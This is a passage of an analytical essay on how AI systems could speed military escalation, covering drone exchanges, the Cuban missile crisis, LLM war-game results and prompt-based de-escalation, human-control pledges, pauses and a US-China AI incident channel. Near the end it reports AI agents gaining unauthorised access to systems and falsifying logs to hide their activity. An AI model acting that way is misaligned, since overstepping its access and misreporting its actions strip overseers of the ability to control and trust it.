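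Air defence has the longest record of automation. Scharre notes that warships and other forces have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, though they have rarely used them in conflicts. Destroying an incoming missile usually ends the exchange, since nothing is left in the air for the other side's system to react to. But a system that also fires at the launcher gives the enemy's automatic defences a new attack to react to. Two states could therefore both automate their defences heavily without much risk of amplification, as long as machines choose only how to intercept and people decide whether to hit back.

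Drones can react to each other quickly when they are close together, but sending more takes time. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 single-use drones, A's first attack uses 10, and each response uses 1.2 times as many as the attack before it. B runs out at the 19th response. If each response takes an hour to prepare and fly, that happens 19 hours after the first attack, which gives leaders time to intervene. The danger is greater if the two fleets are already in the same area when the first drone fires, because that removes most of the delay. Keeping the two sides' drones apart on patrol would slow an exchange even if nobody changed the software.

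Some differences make war more dangerous than trading. All trades in the E-mini go through one exchange, which can stop every trader at the same moment, so no trader gains an advantage during the pause. Hostile states have no shared authority that can stop them all, and one that stops alone may be attacked again while it waits. A falling price also gives traders a chance to profit by buying at low prices, which helps end the crash. In a war, each exchange of fire tends to give both sides more to avenge, and outsiders who might gain from peace have no similarly simple way to bring it about.

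### Whether states would let it happen

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that many accounts of AI and escalation assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, so they have reason to avoid systems with serious safety flaws. Leaders also want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. Scharre agrees that senior American officers strongly favour keeping people in control, but he doubts that this preference will last if a rival gains a clear advantage by removing human control.

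AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that no political leader, democratic or authoritarian, would hand over the most important decision of their life to AI. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Public requests might not mention the most secret projects, but the absence fits what Chinese leaders have said and their general desire for central control.

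The argument is persuasive about nuclear launch, where a person can usually take at least a few minutes. It applies much less to a ship under missile attack or a drone in a dogfight, where waiting for approval could mean losing the fight. AI Frontiers accepts this in part, warning that nobody can predict how opposing military AIs will interact, because governments hide what their systems can do and the systems will probably first meet in a live conflict. It also describes weapons that manoeuvre around sensors at very high speed and could cut the time leaders have to respond to a nuclear attack from 15–30 minutes to under ten. A fast exchange between conventional forces could therefore force human leaders to make a nuclear decision in very little time, even though no machine controls a nuclear weapon.

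The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence that fighting can be fast while political decisions stay slow. Iranian forces tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them, and one military analyst described this cycle as a "90-second war" that lasted for months. This speed did not by itself lead to nuclear use. But the two governments had already chosen to fight, so the case is weak evidence on whether fast systems could start a war that nobody had chosen.

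Requiring a person to approve each response slows the exchange and creates a chance to end it. If an officer approves 95% of the responses a system recommends and any refusal ends the exchange, the chance that 26 responses in a row go ahead is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. That chance falls to about 0.3% if officers approve 80% and rises to 77% if they approve 99%. The benefit depends on officers who are willing to refuse, and both haste and automation bias make refusal less likely. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law extends the comparison with the flash crash to AI that only advises commanders, which is reasonable because an exchange is almost automated when people approve nearly every recommendation.

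A government could also let its system respond freely up to a certain intensity and require approval above it. With g = 1.2, a ceiling of 5 and ten responses a second, the system would reach the ceiling at the ninth response, in less than a second. The government could install this limit without its adversary's agreement. But unlike a trading pause, the limit would stop only one side, so the adversary's system could keep attacking while officials decided what to do.

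## Concessions, pauses and communication

A government that stops its own system gains time to think, but a crisis ends only when both sides accept terms. Leaders reached such terms in the Cuban missile crisis, as they usually have, by giving up part of what they wanted, helping the other side avoid humiliation, talking in private and taking long enough to change their minds.

### How the crisis over Cuba ended

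When Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites. They kept the discovery secret for six days, during which many of them came to prefer a naval blockade. According to Payne, the recorded meetings of Kennedy's committee total 43 hours. The blockade also gave Khrushchev days to reconsider, which an air strike would not have done.

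On 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy then learned that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba. His committee had planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held off. He publicly accepted the offer of the 26th and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided that Moscow did not present this as part of the deal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day, and the Jupiters left Turkey by April 1963.

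The Jupiters were already outdated, so losing them mattered little to Kennedy. Being seen to trade away an ally's missiles under threat would have hurt him far more, both in NATO and at home. Suppose that settling was worth 0.3 more to him than letting the crisis continue, that removing the missiles cost him 0.05, and that public knowledge of the trade would have cost another 0.4. A public trade was then worth 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.15, so he would have refused it. If a private trade had a probability l of leaking, it was worth

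0.25 − 0.4l

which is positive as long as l is below about 63%.

Secrecy protected President Kennedy but not Khrushchev. Khrushchev could not publicly claim the concession on Turkey, so he had to rely on the promise not to invade Cuba to show what he had won. He also had to trust Robert Kennedy's word. When Dobrynin brought a letter that put the arrangement in writing, Robert Kennedy gave it back.

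### What an AI system could do in Kennedy's place

Partial concessions are probably the easiest part. Language models make concessions on price in trade negotiations and nearly always reach a deal. An AI adviser could also search for swaps like the one over missiles in Turkey, in which one side gives up something it hardly needs. It would have to know what each leader cannot be seen doing, and officials may be reluctant to type that into a prompt.

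Private undertakings are harder for AI agents to make. Leaks are more likely because an agent's conversations leave a written record unless someone deletes it, and because agents can be tricked into revealing private information, as one entry did to opposing agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. If the chance of a leak, l, rose from 20% to 70%, the value to Kennedy of the trade over Turkey would fall from 0.17 to −0.03, and he would no longer offer it. Dobrynin also had reason to believe the offer because he knew that the president's brother spoke for the president. An adversary would have less reason to believe the same offer from an AI agent, so a person close to the leader would probably have to confirm it.

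Waiting alone does not make a language model reconsider. If the same version receives the same description of the crisis tomorrow, it is as likely to recommend a strike as it was today. Officials could imitate second thoughts by asking it several times and following the majority, but this makes the model's usual answer even more likely to prevail. If it recommends a strike in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs will do so only 16% of the time, but if it recommends one in 70% of runs, the majority will do so 84% of the time. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds after hearing objections and alternatives, so giving the model new evidence or having it argue for a different option would be closer to their experience.

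### Why no model conceded in Payne's games

No model in Payne's nuclear tournament chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took, returning to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of actions (about 45 of roughly 650). A player choosing at random would have conceded in more than a quarter of its actions.

The win condition may well have discouraged concessions. Every game produced a winner, 18 by knockout and three on the final balance between the sides, so no game could end as the Cuban crisis did, with both leaders able to claim they had achieved something. Escalation also gained territory, so a player that conceded lost territory unless the concession persuaded the opponent to soften later. And because both sides moved at the same time, a player could not make a concession conditional on one from the opponent, whereas Kennedy would remove the Jupiter missiles only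 if the Soviet missiles left Cuba.

But the scoring penalised a return to pre-crisis positions for the same reason, and the models still chose that option about 45 times. Something else, perhaps the wording, may have put them off the concessions. The models saw only descriptions of the options, so they had to judge from the wording how much they would lose by each one. A return to pre-crisis positions can sound even-handed, while a concession sounds like the start of a defeat. Several scenarios also warned against backing down.

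Training is less convincing as the main cause. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where a model answers one question and has no opponent, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its responses, more than any other model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can decline to escalate without giving anything up. GPT-5.2's record in trade negotiations is better evidence that a model can compromise. Its training may still have taught it that leaders in nuclear crises don't compromise, as Panda and Reddie's explanation would suggest. For example, the Kennedy administration kept secret its promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and accounts of the Cuban missile crisis written without knowledge of that promise make the outcome look like a victory for firmness alone.

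Researchers could separate these causes with small changes to Payne's game. In some runs, they could add a mutual withdrawal that ends the game with a gain for both sides. In others, they could change only the names of the existing concessions. If either change raised the rate of concessions to 3%, a tournament of the same size would contain about 20 concessions.

### Reducing escalation with settings and prompts

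*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, tested whether ordinary users can make a model less aggressive. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation simulation, starting from peace, with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing every nation. They chose it partly because it had little safety training and so should be hard to restrain. Scores for each action ranged from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

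Elbaum and Panter either lowered the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition was a summary of research on escalation. The other two changed what each nation reasoned about privately before acting. In the planning version, each nation considered how to pursue its objectives without provoking unwanted reactions, while in the de-escalation version it considered only how to reduce risk by de-escalating. They ran each version ten times.

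| | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | −28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions over its ten runs, while the version with the de-escalation prompt produced none. Escalation rose over the 14 days in every version, but by the last day it was about 40% lower with the de-escalation prompt or the lowest temperature than in the original.

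Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely action more often, so it probably works much like taking the majority of several answers. This helps if the model rarely chooses violence, but it would not help if the model's most likely choice is a strike. Elbaum and Panter note that an earlier comparison found large differences in escalation between models even at a temperature of 0.

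These results don't show whether the restraint would survive an adversary that exploits it, as Claude exploited GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games. All eight nations used the same model and instructions, so restrained nations dealt only with other restrained nations. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether nations achieved their objectives. A prompt that always favours de-escalation suits a frightened adversary but not an opportunist, and the model receives it before anyone knows which it is facing. The planning prompt reduced escalation by less, but it might work better against an opportunist because it keeps the nation's objectives in view.

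A direct test would be to give seven nations the de-escalation prompt and tell the eighth to take whatever it could. If the seven lost a great deal, real governments would probably delete the prompt early in a serious crisis, when they needed it most. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that a user can easily change a model's behaviour, and that another user could reverse the change just as easily.

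### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. A month later, an American defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that a person act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

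A state that keeps this promise will not build a machine that launches by itself, like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys. It could still rely on software that gives its leaders a false warning, or lose a conventional battle fought at machine speed and turn to nuclear weapons out of desperation. Other states also cannot easily check whether it has kept the promise.

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping apparently extended the principle to conventional forces when they met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. In the same interview he said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, a much broader commitment that could cover a ship's automatic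 missile defences. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

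The definition matters because a fast exchange can start with something minor, such as one drone firing on another. If the rule covers only major operations, machines could still take the first several steps. Both countries also want to use more AI in their forces. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Frudd also mentions two Senate bills from June that are meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI. Congress had not passed them by late November.

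Limits on delegated authority can cover these smaller steps. A navy might allow a ship's system to fire only at incoming missiles, or only within a certain area. Such limits stop a system from crossing thresholds that its owner has thought of, but not thresholds that only the adversary sees.

Governments also need to decide what an AI system may concede. An agent that can make threats but not offers can only hold its position or escalate. Robert Kennedy was useful in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis because his brother, the president, had authorised him to offer the removal of US Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A government could let its agent explore possible terms but require a person to confirm them. The delay would rarely be dangerous. A government could also let an AI-controlled patrol boat turn back without permission but not open fire, as long as the boat didn't turn back so predictably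 that an adversary could exploit it.

### When human approval changes little

Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, 90 against real attackers and 10 because of false alarms. An officer who sees only the system's recommendations cannot tell these cases apart, even if the officer is careful and has no automation bias. The officer can approve all of them, including the 10 mistakes, or refuse all of them and leave the real attacks unanswered.

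Suppose the officer also has a second, independent sensor that confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms. If the officer approves strikes only when this sensor confirms an attack, mistaken strikes fall from 10 to 2, but the officer also turns down four or five justified ones. The improvement comes from the second sensor, so it disappears if checking that sensor takes three minutes and the officer has 20 seconds. It also shrinks if both sensors tend to make the same mistakes, or if the system decides which of the second sensor's readings to display.

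A system that consults an officer before firing also needs a default for when the officer doesn't answer. If it fires unless the officer objects within 20 seconds, it treats a distracted officer's silence as approval. If it holds fire until the officer agrees, a ship could be lost while the officer is distracted. Firing without approval is easier to justify against an incoming missile than against the country that launched it, because retaliation can usually wait.

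Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to judge how much time each type of decision needs.

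### What makes a pause safe

A required pause could stop an automated exchange of fire before it grew and give people time to find out whether the first shot was an accident. For example, two states could agree to stop offensive action for six hours after any exchange of fire between their uncrewed systems.

Suppose the pause is worth 1 to A if B also stops, but A loses L if B uses the time to attack or to move into a better position. If c is the probability that B complies, A should pause only when

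c > L/(1 + L)

With L = 5, B has to be at least 83% likely to comply. If A could detect cheating within minutes and respond at once, reducing L to 0.5, a 33% chance would be enough. Monitoring therefore makes a pause safer by discouraging cheating and by limiting the damage if cheating happens anyway.

Both sides also have to stop at nearly the same moment. Without a shared authority like the exchange that halted trading in the flash crash, they would have to agree beforehand on a signal that starts the pause. They would need to leave missile defences running, since neither side would pause if doing so made it an easy target. They would also have to stop moving forces forward, or one side could end the pause much stronger than it began. Like a safe Pareto improvement, the arrangement works only if neither side expects to be worse off for joining it.

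A pause is least safe when one side fears losing its weapons if it waits. A state that expects an attack on its missile launchers as soon as the pause ends has a reason to fire its missiles shortly before then. Mobile launchers and submarines reduce this danger because they are more likely to survive an attack. A state that has them could even risk a short pause on its own, much as Kennedy could risk not retaliating when the U-2 was shot down.

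Governments can also slow a crisis without a formal pause by choosing slower moves. Kennedy's blockade kept up the pressure on Khrushchev while leaving several days for letters and meetings. A state could likewise gain time by answering a drone attack with crewed ships instead of drones, though it would put the crews at risk.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. The United States and China announced something similar for AI in September 2026. Both announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a communication channel for incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House published its version on 25 September, and China published its own a day later. At the same summit, the two countries also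 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would trigger it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents and said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen the following week. China's account of that meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the two sides announced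 no major breakthrough. By late November neither government appeared to have said that the channel was working.

Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about when the two governments should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent has already opened files on a government portal in Australia. If one did the same in China, the governments would have to call each other under Triolo's threshold but might not have to under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial reports, but it would also get officials used to the channel before a crisis.

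A government can report an incident only if it knows about it. Triolo said that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Even prompt reports could be wrong, because an agent may hide what it did. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so investigators would want records that an agent could not alter.

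The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack if the explanation arrives before that side responds. It would do little about a deliberate attack or a dispute in which both sides already understand each other. It is also too slow for an exchange between drones that lasts seconds, unless a pause stops the drones first.

Governments may also choose not to use the channel, perhaps to hide a weakness or keep the adversary guessing. Similarly, no model in Payne's games told its opponent about an accident. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Washington and Beijing could make silence harder to justify by agreeing in advance to report certain incidents within a fixed time. The first message would need to include only a few facts, such as which system was involved and whether its owner has shut it down.
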